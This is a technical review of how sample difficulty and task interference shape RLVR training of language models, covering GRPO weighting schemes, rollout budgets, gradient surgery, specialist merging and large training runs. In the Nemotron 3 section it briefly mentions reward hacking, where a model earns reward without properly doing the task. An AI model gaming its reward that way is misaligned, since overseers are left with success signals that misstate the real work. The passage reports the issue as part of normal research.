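A success on a hard problem can also teach the model something wrong. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted problems into easy, medium and hard by the starting model's results on eight attempts. Hard problems were those it failed all eight times. One experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math models on a single problem at a time, using ten problems from each level. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems helped too, but others lowered accuracy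 well below its starting value.

Some rewarded attempts contained no valid reasoning. In one, the model answered a geometry question with just the number 40, which happened to be correct. GRPO strongly reinforces the only correct attempt in a group, even if it was a guess.

To look for changes inside the network, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Their version also accounts for token order. They trained it on the activations of a model trained on all the problems, then used it unchanged on three other models, one trained only on easy problems, one on medium and one on hard. They counted the reasoning-related features that grew much stronger in one of these three models but not in the other two.

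There were five such features after easy training, four after medium training and 35 after hard training. Medium problems strengthened features linked to drawing conclusions and checking proofs. Hard problems often weakened reasoning features and strengthened superficial ones, such as those for letters that label points in a diagram.

The 35 new features don't necessarily contradict the claim that reinforcement learning leaves a model's features almost unchanged. A feature can become more active without any change in how the network represents text, for example because the model now writes a different kind of response. The count also doesn't measure interference, because each model trained on only one level of difficulty.

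The difficulty labels are also rough. A problem might be labelled hard if a model fails it in all eight attempts. Chakma and colleagues estimate that if the same model were tested twice this way, only 63% of the problems labelled hard in at least one test would be labelled hard in both. They estimate that reaching 80% would take about 40 attempts per problem. These figures depend on the model and the data, but any study that sorts problems by a handful of rollouts will mislabel some of them.

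In the sample-difficulty study, adding hard problems to a training set of easy and medium ones lowered overall performance. The hard problems may have reinforced bad habits or taken rollouts away from more useful problems. Training on the hard problems alone gave a Minerva score of 15.8%, compared with 25.4% for the full set. The researchers then made the hard problems easier by supplying the answer and asking for one of the original quantities instead. Training on the rewritten problems raised the Minerva score to 26.5%. Neither version of the hard set included the easy problems, so their absence can't explain the improvement.

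## Changing the weights, the budget or the grouping of tasks

Trying different remedies for stalled learning can also help identify its cause. If the gradients from hard problems are too small, giving those problems more weight should help. If the model's rollouts contain no successes on hard problems, sampling more rollouts should help. If training on easy problems undoes progress on hard ones, gradient surgery or separate training should help. Most remedies change more than one of these things, so the controls matter as much as the gains. A method can also raise scores without helping the model solve harder problems, by preventing performance from deteriorating during a long training run.

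### More weight on harder problems

Decugis and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared ways of weighting problems on models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Their Power α method multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$, where $p$ is the group's solve rate. The coupling function becomes

$$g(p)=p(1-p)^{\alpha}$$

which peaks at $p=1/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha=1$ this is average-reward training, with its peak at 50%. Setting $\alpha=2$ moves the peak to 33%.

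For a problem that the model almost never solves, $(1-p)^\alpha$ is close to 1 whatever $\alpha$ is, so the method mainly reduces the pull of easy problems. If the model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and an easy one 90% of the time, the hard problem's $g$ is 0.11 times the easy one's at $\alpha=1$ and 1.09 times at $\alpha=2$. In the two-task model, the weaker task gets worse when this ratio is below 0.5, so raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 would stop the hard problem's decline. But earlier in training, when the model solves the easy problem only 30% of the time, the ratio is 0.07 even at $\alpha=2$, too low to protect the hard problem.

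The table shows results in percent on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 454 programming problems. Dr. GRPO, which uses average-reward weights, is the comparison.

| Method | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@100 | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 37.5 | 69.0 |
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Power α = 2 | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

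With the 7B model, Power α raised pass@100 by 3.5 points over Dr. GRPO, or about 16 problems, so the model solved more of the hard ones. Power α gave no gain with the 32B model. The researchers had filtered easy problems out of that model's training set, which may have left less for the new weights to correct. However, the two setups also differed in group size and response length.

Favouring still harder problems did not help. Training the 7B model directly for pass@8 gave a pass@100 of 61.1%, lower than Dr. GRPO's, though this version also ignores failed attempts. The best pass@100 scores came from weights that peak at solve rates between 25% and 40%. Decugis and colleagues explain that the signal from harder problems is noisy because it comes from very few successes.

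The weights can also lead to a much lower pass@1. On AIME 2025, which was outside the training data, the 32B model's pass@1 was 27.4% after Power α and 46.1% after Dr. GRPO. But its pass@100 was higher after Power α, at 84.6% against 80.0%. This resembles the conflict between pass@1 and pass@k that Barakat and colleagues analysed.

FADE (Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy) adjusts $\alpha$ during training so that the peak stays at the current average solve rate. $\alpha$ is 4 when the model succeeds on 20% of attempts and falls to 1 when it succeeds on 50%. FADE also gives failed attempts more weight when the model's outputs become too predictable. Without this adjustment, the variety of outputs collapsed, so part of FADE's advantage comes from steadier training. On an earlier version of the benchmark, FADE and Power α reached nearly the same pass@100 with the 7B model (82.0% and 82.1%),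 but FADE took 30,000 steps and Power α took 50,000.

### Software tasks the model never practised

Decugis and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a software agent on 4,522 tasks from R2E-Gym. Each attempt could take up to 128 turns and earned a reward only if the finished code passed hidden tests. They then tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues.

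They described each task by its log-odds of success, $\ell$, and fitted a straight line to the change during training:

$$\ell_{\text{after}}=\Lambda+\nu\,\ell_{\text{before}}+\text{noise}$$

The shift $\Lambda$ is the improvement common to all tasks, and the stretch $\nu$ is above 1 when easier tasks gain more. With $\Lambda=1.5$ and $\nu=1$, a task at 50% would rise to 82% and a task at 1% to 4.3%. With $\nu=1.23$, the value that fitted the Dr. GRPO run, the first task would still reach 82% but the second would reach only 1.5%.

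Coupling alone predicts a stretch of 1.19, assuming that each task learns only from its own gradient, at a speed set by $g(p)$, without interference. Coupling therefore accounts for most of the disadvantage of hard tasks in this run. As expected, changing the coupling with Power α and MaxRL kept $\nu$ at about 1 or slightly below.

The change also shows up in pass@k. According to the fitted curves, doubling the number of attempts cut the share of unsolved tasks by 24% before training, 21% after Dr. GRPO and 24% after Power α. Extra attempts were therefore as useful after Power α as before training, as one would expect if hard tasks had kept pace with easy ones.

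The software experiments also give the clearest sign that transfer can outweigh interference. Pass@1 rose from 0.44 to 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified tasks, which the model had never practised, and from 0.44 to 0.74 on the training tasks. The choice of test set might explain part of this difference, but within the training set, too, the model did as well on tasks it was seeing for the first time as on tasks it had practised before.

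Most of the improvement on a task therefore came from practice on other tasks. The model did not get worse at tasks it had not yet practised, as it would have if updates on other tasks had mainly done harm. This seems to contradict the assumption that the model improves at each task only through that task's own gradient. Decugis and colleagues reconcile the result with the assumption by treating tasks of similar difficulty as one task, because the model often solves them in similar ways.

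The result applies to tasks that have a lot in common. An agent that gets better at navigating a code repository or running tests can use those skills on almost every task. The run started from a base model, so some of the gain may have come from learning to use the tools at all. The average starting rate of 44% is far above the near-zero rates that Qu and colleagues studied. Some tasks could also have got worse without this showing in the averages, and Decugis and colleagues do not say which weights produced these figures.

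The hardest training tasks did stall. In the Dr. GRPO run, the share of groups with no success in eight attempts stopped falling after about 200 steps, at around 24%. The shift $\Lambda$ stopped growing at about the same time. Ray interference predicts that hard tasks recover once there is little left to learn on easier ones. Instead, these tasks stopped improving when the general improvement ended, which suggests that their earlier gains came from transfer. But some of them may have been impossible, and a recovery may have been too slow to show up during the run.

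But slow learning cannot explain every loss. Decugis and colleagues simulated training in which performance on each problem depended only on that problem's own gradient, and performance could not fall on any of them. Pass@k fell below its starting value only when they added an effect of shared parameters, in which the model becomes more confident on problems it usually solves and loses rare correct solutions to others.

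### Better weights or more rollouts?

MaxRL, the method based on log-likelihood, also gives hard problems more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares it with GRPO and with RLOO, an average-reward method that uses the other rollouts in the group as the baseline. The researchers trained a network of about 3 million parameters to find paths through mazes. They used a million different mazes, so repetition was not an issue. A short period of supervised training ensured that the network could solve some of the mazes before reinforcement learning began.

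MaxRL did better with 4 rollouts per maze than RLOO did with 128, and better with 16 than GRPO did with 128. RLOO and GRPO had many more attempts in which to find a success, so missing signal cannot explain their worse results. The way they weighted successes must have mattered more. A modest change in weighting was enough to beat RLOO, since with 4 rollouts MaxRL weights an almost unsolvable maze at most three times as heavily as one the network always solves.

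After training with GRPO or RLOO, pass@k on new mazes was barely higher than pass@1, so the networks solved a given maze almost every time or almost never. The gap was larger after MaxRL. Coupling predicts this pattern, but more weight on hard mazes would also protect them from interference by easy ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Larger models showed similar gains, with the extra weight helping them solve harder problems. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using 16 rollouts per problem. During training, MaxRL found at least one correct solution to more of the problems than GRPO did, and the gap persisted. MaxRL improved pass@k over both GRPO and the starting model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

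In a run on grade-school mathematics with a 360-million-parameter model, much of MaxRL's benefit came from steadier training. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, while MaxRL improved more slowly at first and overtook them after about 30. Pass@k fell far below its starting value with GRPO and RLOO, but with MaxRL it stayed above that value for much of the run.

The best time to favour hard problems is still unclear. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with weights that favoured either hard or easy problems. Favouring hard problems gave the best results on AIME 2025, while favouring easy ones did slightly better at pass@1 on two easier benchmarks. Progress was faster early on with the easy weighting and better later with the hard one, so Yu and colleagues recommend moving from easy to hard. However, they measured progress by the number of correct responses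 in a batch, which naturally rises fastest when a model concentrates on easy problems. FADE moves from hard to easy instead.

### Spending rollouts where they produce a signal

More attempts can supply a missing signal, but they take a lot of compute. At a solve rate of 1%, a trainer needs about 100 rollouts to get one group of eight that contains a success.

Several methods therefore move rollouts away from the hardest problems. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) describes a method that makes a few attempts at a problem and then decides whether to continue, keep the group or give up, aiming to get as many useful groups as possible per rollout. *TRACE* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents and can also start new attempts from the middle of an earlier one. With a fixed budget, it produced mixed outcomes more often than spreading the rollouts evenly. These methods reduce waste, but a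 rule that counts only useful groups scores a problem with a 50% success rate about 13 times as high as one with a 1% success rate.

*Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) addresses a related difficulty, that a few early failures can stop a hard problem from getting more attempts. Its method, HORA, makes a few attempts at every problem, estimates the solve rates and assigns the remaining rollouts to the problems with the largest expected benefit. If it used the observed success rate as its estimate, a problem with no successes so far would normally get no more attempts. With four initial attempts, this would happen 81% of the time to a problem with a solve rate of 5%. HORA instead estimates solve rates with a statistical model, so a few failures don't necessarily produce an estimate of zero.

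Zhou and colleagues also avoid the hardest problems. Their method, CoDaPO, scores each problem by the model's confidence and error rate, then samples the highest-scoring ones again. They report better accuracy than GRPO across twelve benchmarks under comparable budgets. But CoDaPO also reweights the updates, removes the penalty for drifting from the starting model and changes how the loss averages over tokens, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra rollouts.

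In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave weak tasks more rollouts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown (arithmetic puzzles), Zebra (logic puzzles) and ARC (inferring a rule from three examples). ARC groups were much more likely than Zebra groups to contain only successes or only failures. A common fix, used in the DAPO algorithm, is to discard such groups and sample replacements. When the training set mixes tasks, this fills the batch with the tasks that most often provide a signal.

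The method sets a target share for each task and keeps sampling until enough useful groups fill that share or it reaches a limit. If 80% of a task's groups give no signal, it draws five times as many problems from that task. It also raises the target share of tasks that have low rewards or are improving slowly. It uses rewards rather than the GRPO loss to identify these tasks because the loss can be zero for both failed and mastered tasks.

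In the three-task experiment, accuracy on the worst task was at least 6 points higher than with any other method, and average accuracy also rose. With nine tasks (three difficulty levels of each puzzle), the strongest setting raised worst-task accuracy by 16 points over GRPO and 6 over DAPO, but lowered the average. The worst-task gain came from solving more hard Zebra puzzles, not just from stability. Weaker settings improved accuracy on hard tasks relative to DAPO but reduced it on easy ones.

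These results suggest that missing signal and dilution held the weak tasks back. They don't show whether the tasks interfered, because the method changes both how much signal a task provides and how much of the batch it gets. Ramesh and colleagues also tried training on one puzzle family after another, which worked less well than training on them together. The best of these runs reached 41.1% on its worst task, compared with 46.3% for joint training, and the models tended to forget earlier families.

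### Gradient surgery in language models

Gradient surgery targets interference more directly. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, scored by a checker, and general chat, scored by a reward model. In Llama-3.1-8B, they often found a negative cosine between the two tasks' gradients.

They compared three ways of training on an equal mixture. The first added the gradients. The second applied PCGrad, the projection method from robot-arm research, to the whole network at once. The third, their own, applied it separately to each module, such as an attention or feed-forward block, so that a conflict in one part of the network wouldn't alter the update in the others. The overall score in the table also includes instruction following and general knowledge and reasoning.

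| Model | Method | Mathematics | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Plain mixture | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| | Whole-network surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| | Surgery per module | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain mixture | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| | Whole-network surgery | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| | Surgery per module | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |

Both kinds of surgery raised the overall score, but the gains were mostly in chat. When surgery was applied per module, a single benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, accounted for almost nine tenths of the improvement in Qwen's chat average. Qwen's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems, rose from 10.8% to 14.2%, or about one problem. These results give little evidence that surgery helps models solve hard mathematics problems.

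They are better evidence of conflict between different kinds of tasks. Even when mathematics made up 90% of the mixture, which should leave little dilution, the model did worse at mathematics than a model trained only on mathematics. But part of the gain from surgery may come from rebalancing the two tasks. Normalising the advantages within each task doesn't remove any conflict, yet it raised Qwen's overall score to 41.9, a third of the improvement from surgery per module. Kurin and colleagues had found a larger effect of this kind in robot-arm tasks, where well-tuned plain training matched PCGrad.

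Gradients can also conflict when one model plays two roles. In *ACE-SQL* (2026), a single model learns both to choose the relevant parts of a database and to write the query. Without gradient surgery, the two roles' gradients conflicted frequently throughout training, and adding them together could make the model worse at both. The paper uses PCGrad to stabilise training across the two roles, but it doesn't test whether easy problems suppress hard ones.

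### Training specialists and combining them

Training a separate copy of the model for each subject removes interference between subjects during reinforcement learning. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares this with mixed training. The researchers first gave Qwen3-4B-Base supervised training on 14 million examples, then used GRPO to train five specialists, in mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use. They combined the specialists by training one model to imitate the relevant specialist on each type of problem. They trained another model on all five subjects together from the start.

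| Benchmark | Specialist in that subject | Combined specialists | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 70.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 58.9 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| Instructions (IFBench) | 59.5 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |

The mixed model did slightly worse than the specialists in programming but better in mathematics, instruction following and tool use. Strong interference between the subjects should have left it well behind. Training it took 58.3% as many GPU hours as training the specialists and combining them. When the researchers shortened the specialists' training to make the budgets similar, the mixed model scored 4.15 points higher on average across nine benchmarks.

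The mixed model probably also had less practice in each subject. Each specialist trained for 400 steps and the mixed model for 1,000. If the mixed run sampled problems in proportion to the sizes of the five data sets, it had the equivalent of about 250 steps of mathematics and 120 of tool use. In that case, positive transfer must have made up for the lost practice and for any interference. Tool use did not improve when the model trained only on other subjects, but it did when training combined those subjects with practice in tool use.

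*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Merged specialists and a jointly trained model had statistically indistinguishable scores on the main measure, though the test was too noisy to detect a difference of one or two tasks. The specialists' parameter changes were almost at right angles to each other, which suggests that the tasks neither helped nor harmed one another much. But these are the net changes from separate runs, and gradients might still conflict at times during a joint run.

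The merging method affects such comparisons. When Cai and colleagues averaged the parameters of their mathematics and chat specialists, the merged model scored 59.6 in mathematics but only 6.9 in chat. Averaging two models that started from the same parameters halves the changes each one learned, so a poor score doesn't prove that the tasks would interfere in joint training.

These comparisons separate problems by subject or type of task, but the ray interference claim about language models concerns difficulty. A model trained only on mathematics still trains on easy and hard problems together. If the easy problems suppress learning on the hard ones, this would happen in both the specialist and the mixed model, so comparing them would show no difference.

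## What large training runs show

If ray interference matters at scale, a model that trains on thousands of problems should learn them in sequence, stall in between and leave the hardest until last. Most published accounts of large runs report only averages, which can hide this pattern. A study of how to allocate a fixed amount of computation examines individual problems in the most detail.

### More attempts or more updates?

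In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to work out how a trainer should divide a budget of rollouts, which equals the number of problems per batch times the rollouts per problem times the number of updates. Qu and Setlur, who blamed ray interference in the experiments with mixed mathematics problems, also worked on this study, so it is not an independent check of their claim.

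The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an easy and a hard set of mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved each easy problem in 30–60% of 16 attempts and each hard problem at most once in 16. On both sets, the best number of rollouts per problem grew with the budget and then levelled off, at about 512 for the easy set and 128 for the hard one. More rollouts per problem mainly helped the model solve easy problems on all four of four attempts, while on hard problems they helped it succeed at least once in four. Even more rollouts per problem gave worse results on the hard set, because many went to problems that never produced a success, which left fewer updates for the rest.

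The researchers explain the benefit of large groups by interference. Their argument starts from a single problem where every possible response has its own parameter. After $t$ updates with $n$ rollouts each, the expected distance from perfect performance is at most of the order

$$\frac{A}{nt}+\frac{B}{t}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. The first term depends only on the total number of rollouts, but the second shrinks only with more updates. A trainer with a fixed budget should therefore prefer many updates with small groups. The experiments favoured large groups instead, and the researchers attribute the difference to interference between problems.

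But a language model differs from this idealised learner in many other ways. In an experiment described in the web version of the study, the researchers updated the model on 64 rollouts per problem but calculated the baseline from 256. The result fell between those of ordinary training with 64 rollouts and with 256, so part of the benefit of extra rollouts came from a more accurate baseline. The researchers credit most of the rest to broader exploration.

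Larger groups also lead GRPO to give hard problems more weight relative to easier ones. With 128 rollouts per problem, a problem with a 1% solve rate gets about 0.18 times the weight of one with a 30% solve rate, compared with 0.06 times with eight rollouts. Progress on hard problems would therefore lag less even if no gradients conflicted.

Solve rates on individual training problems are stronger evidence. Every problem in the easy set started with a solve rate of 30–60%, yet a noticeable share ended with no successes at all. Slow learning can't cause such a fall. With the same total number of rollouts, groups of 128 rollouts left fewer problems at zero than groups of eight. On the hard set, training with small groups raised the solve rates of some problems close to 100%, while the share of problems at zero rose for part of the run.

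The comparison between group sizes has two weaknesses. If the researchers took solve rates from the training rollouts, a problem with a true rate of 30% would show no success in a group of eight about 6% of the time. The two runs also had different amounts of training, despite having the same number of rollouts. On the easy set, the run with small groups had gone through the problems 16 times and the other run only once. Under the study's rule for learning rates, each update in the small-group run used a quarter of the other run's learning rate, which still adds up to four times as much parameter movement. Some of the unevenness may have come from this extra training.

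The falls in solve rate also differ from those in the two-task model, where a single conflicting task can push another down only if the weaker one's solve rate is below about 15%. For a problem that starts at 30% to fall, several others would have to conflict with it at once, or there would have to be another cause, such as a loss of variety after repeated practice on the same problems. Cheng, Xie and colleagues measured solve rates but not gradients, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

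### A milder cost from easy problems

The same researchers also trained on three mixtures of 5,000 problems each. The first contained only hard problems, which the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. The second was half hard and half easy. The third was half hard, with the other half split between easy problems and very easy ones, which the starting model solved 60–90% of the time.

Training only on hard problems made the model much worse at easy ones. The half-and-half mixture largely prevented that, though the model did about 2% worse on the hard problems. In the earlier experiment by Qu and colleagues, however, adding 1,000 easy problems cut pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2%. One likely reason is that Qu and colleagues tested the model on the hard problems it had trained on, while this study used held-out ones.

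The third mixture gave worse results than the second on both hard and easy problems. Dilution can't explain the drop in performance on hard problems, because both mixtures contained the same number of them. The very easy problems may have interfered more than the easy ones they replaced, or the model may have learned less from them.

### Why the average looks smooth

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found no staircases in a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on mathematics and regularly measured the average solve rate on 1,000 held-out problems. The curves had a simple S-shape:

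$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting solve rate, $C$ is the computation spent so far and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and a larger $B$ makes the rise steeper. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the solve rate over the next 50,000.

This smoothness is compatible with the model learning every problem in one sudden step. Suppose each problem that the model will eventually learn jumps from failure to success at its own moment. The average gain at any point is then just the share of problems that have jumped so far. If the logarithms of the jump times follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, that share is exactly

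$$\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Khatri and colleagues fitted this same formula. With their typical $B$ of about 2, the middle 80% of the jumps would span a ninefold range of computation.

Coupling produces a wide spread of learning times. In the two-task model without the shared bias, a problem that starts with a solve rate of 0.1% takes about ten times as long to learn as one that starts at 1%. A training set with a broad range of starting solve rates will therefore have a broad range of learning times, and the jumps will overlap.

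The test also couldn't detect a jump on a single problem. If one problem out of 1,000 goes from never solved to always solved, the average rises by 0.1 points, but sampling error with 16 attempts per problem can be as large as 0.4 points.

The smooth curve rules out a long stall on most problems at once, at least after the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which most of the fits leave out because including them made the fits less stable. The curve also shows that transfer is positive on average. The model never trained on the held-out problems, so all of its improvement on them came from practice on others, as with the unpractised software tasks of Decugis and colleagues.

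Average scores can improve smoothly even when progress on individual subjects is uneven. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted similar curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then extended the runs to step 350. The curves predicted the later results well for mathematics and the overall average, but less well for coding and planning. Scores on individual benchmarks were also less stable than their average.

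A model's average score can stay flat while the set of problems it can solve keeps changing. *RLoop* (2025) tracked which problems a model could solve over the course of training. The model kept learning to solve new problems but also kept losing the ability to solve old ones. Learning was faster at first, and the overall score stopped rising once the losses caught up. This plateau differs from the one in the two-task model, where performance on the weak task barely changes. Interference may cause the losses, but the overall score doesn't show which problems displaced which.

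A low ceiling can also have causes unrelated to the problems. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision. Small rounding differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them had been distorting the updates.

### Dropping problems the model has mastered

Khatri and colleagues also tested removing a problem for the rest of the run once the model's recorded solve rate on it reached 90%. This raised the fitted ceiling compared with sampling all problems evenly.

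The effect looked smaller when they combined the filter with their other improvements in one recipe and then removed one at a time. Most of these versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they got there. Three repeats of the full recipe gave an estimated error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, so a small real difference would be hard to detect.

This filter probably removes easy problems too late to prevent much interference with hard ones. By the time an easy problem reaches a 95% solve rate, its pull under average-reward training is less than a fifth of its maximum, and in the two-task model the weaker task has usually begun to recover. Dilution is a simpler explanation for the gain. At a 95% solve rate, 44% of groups of 16 rollouts are entirely correct and provide no signal, so the filter frees many rollouts for problems the model can still learn from.

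The researchers measured the benefit on a random sample of problems, so the result doesn't show whether hard problems gained more than others. They also varied the group size from 8 to 32 while keeping the total batch size fixed, and the curves barely changed. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found larger effects, but over a much wider range of group sizes.

### Finishing on the hardest problems

In *DRIVE*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues at Tencent (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model for programming contests, ending with hard problems alone. After supervised training, the first reinforcement learning stage used about 9,000 problems of mixed difficulty, with eight rollouts each. The second stage started with the 72 hardest problems from a set of 175, then narrowed to the hardest 50 and finally the hardest 25, with at least 64 rollouts per problem.

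The table shows pass@1, in percent, on three sets of problems that the model had not trained on.

| Training | LiveCodeBench 08–11 | LeetCode contests | Codeforces contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 57.8 | 11.5 |
| All 9,000 problems, one stage | 67.6 | 59.2 | 10.2 |
| Hard stage only | 63.6 | 55.0 | 14.2 |
| Both stages | 69.9 | 65.3 | 18.2 |
| Both stages, more hard problems | 71.2 | 67.8 | 18.8 |

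Codeforces was the hardest of the three. Training on the full range of problems did not improve the score, while the two-stage recipe raised it by 6.7 points. Ray interference predicts this pattern, though with only 33 Codeforces problems, the gain amounts to about two more solved per attempt.

The second stage of the recipe changes several things at once. It removes the easy problems, concentrates practice on a few dozen problems, and allows longer responses than the first stage. It also uses larger groups, which supply much more signal, since a problem with a 5% solve rate yields at least one success in 34% of groups of eight but in 96% of groups of 64. The longer responses alone don't explain the gain, because the one-stage run on all 9,000 problems also allowed them. The researchers conclude that easy problems dilute the signal and can destabilise training, but they don't describe testing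 the large groups on a mixture that still contained easy problems.

With a larger model, the first stage lowered the Codeforces score from 15.5% to 12.3%, and the second raised it to 19.4%. This is only weak evidence of suppression followed by recovery, because the drop amounts to about one problem. The first stage also limited responses to half the length allowed in the test, which could have hurt performance on problems that need long solutions.

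Zhu, Cai and colleagues also report learning curves for individual problems, which accounts of large models rarely include. They trained on four problems together, with eight rollouts each.

| Problem | Start | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 36.7% |
| 2 | 15.6% | about 80% |
| 3 | 22% | about 80% |
| 4 | 12.5% | about 12.5% |

Problems 1, 2 and 4 had starting solve rates within four percentage points of each other but ended far apart, so coupling to the starting solve rate can't explain the difference. A lack of signal doesn't explain it either, because a problem with a 12.5% solve rate yields at least one success in about two thirds of groups.

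Interference is also a poor explanation for problem 1. When the researchers trained the model on it alone, the model learned it more slowly than when they trained it on all four problems together. In other experiments, training on a single problem hardly affected performance on the rest, and learning one hard problem sometimes helped with others. These experiments were small, and the group of four contained no problem that the model almost never solved, but they suggest that some problems resist training for reasons specific to those problems, like the ones that Chen and colleagues found.

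### Many subjects in one run

NVIDIA used to train its models on different kinds of task in separate stages, but it trained the Nemotron 3 family on all of them at once, including mathematics, programming, search and general tool use. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes this as more stable, better overall and less prone to reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing the task properly. The smallest model improved steadily on a wide range of benchmarks during training.

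Training in stages often made some abilities worse. Updates on a new task damaged an old one, which is interference in the broad sense but not ray interference. The old task no longer provides any reward once its stage ends, so no gradient from it corrects the damage. Joint training includes that gradient in each update, and the gradient grows as performance on the old task falls from a high level. Joint training would not fix ray interference, because ray interference slows learning on tasks that are still in the mixture.

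Later models in the family keep the joint stage but add others around it. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), joint training helps prevent regressions on individual tasks. NVIDIA trains the model on software engineering in a separate stage because those rollouts take much longer to generate and would delay training on the other tasks. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA combined problems with checkable answers and tasks scored by a reward model in one stage, then used the resulting model as the starting point for specialised teacher models. A separate stage in these recipes therefore does not necessarily mean that the tasks interfere.

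Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its model only for software engineering. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run that started with a model of about a trillion parameters and used each problem only once. Later in the run, the team gave more weight to harder problems, judging difficulty by how many turns and how much reasoning the model's attempts took. The average score and the best result from several attempts both rose throughout.

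Cursor did not divide advantages by their standard deviation, so its training kept the same coupling as plain average-reward training, which produces worse plateaus than GRPO in the two-task model. The steady rise therefore suggests that strong coupling need not cause a visible stall when tasks have a lot in common. The increasing share of hard problems may also have helped, but the report includes no comparison run without it.

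### Does training widen or narrow what a model can solve?

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to solve new problems or just makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve, a debate summarised by Cheng, Huang and colleagues. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models solved more problems than their starting models when both had a few attempts at each problem, but fewer when both had many. ProRL (2025) reported the opposite after longer training. Khatri and colleagues write that the ProRL run took about 2,000 updates on a mixture of reasoning tasks and uncovered solution strategies beyond the starting model's abilities.

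Recent results suggest that training can either lower or raise the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared models before and after training, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the starting model rarely solved, training Qwen3-14B on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

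The direction of the change depended on the model, the training data and the benchmark. Training on the same mathematics problems moved pass@1024 on one year's AIME in opposite directions for Qwen and a Gemma model. For Qwen, adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the change on a programming benchmark.

The researchers classified the strategies in 16 responses to each of 240 questions, before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. Some of these strategies were probably not new, since a strategy that the starting model uses in 5% of its responses has a 44% chance of being absent from a sample of 16.

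Small benchmarks make the dispute harder to settle. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.7% on it with 128 attempts before training, 40.0% after ordinary training and 53.3% after training with a curriculum. With 256 attempts, all three versions of the model scored 53.3%.

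### What a fall in pass@k can mean

A small drop in solve rate on rarely solved problems can cause a large fall in pass@k. For example, a drop from 1% to 0.2% lowers pass@256 from 92% to 40%. Ray interference could cause such a drop, but so could other processes.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues proved that a preference for certain strategies can by itself lower pass@k on new problems. In their model, the policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training strengthens the strategies that work on the training problems, and this preference carries over to similar-looking problems. If a new problem needs a different strategy, the policy becomes less likely to solve it. For the choice of strategy, the proof assumes that the training problems have no features in common, so they can't interfere with one another.

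Benchmark problems also provide no reward that could restore lost performance, whereas the neglected training problems in ray interference do. A decline on benchmarks is therefore closer to ordinary forgetting and may be permanent.

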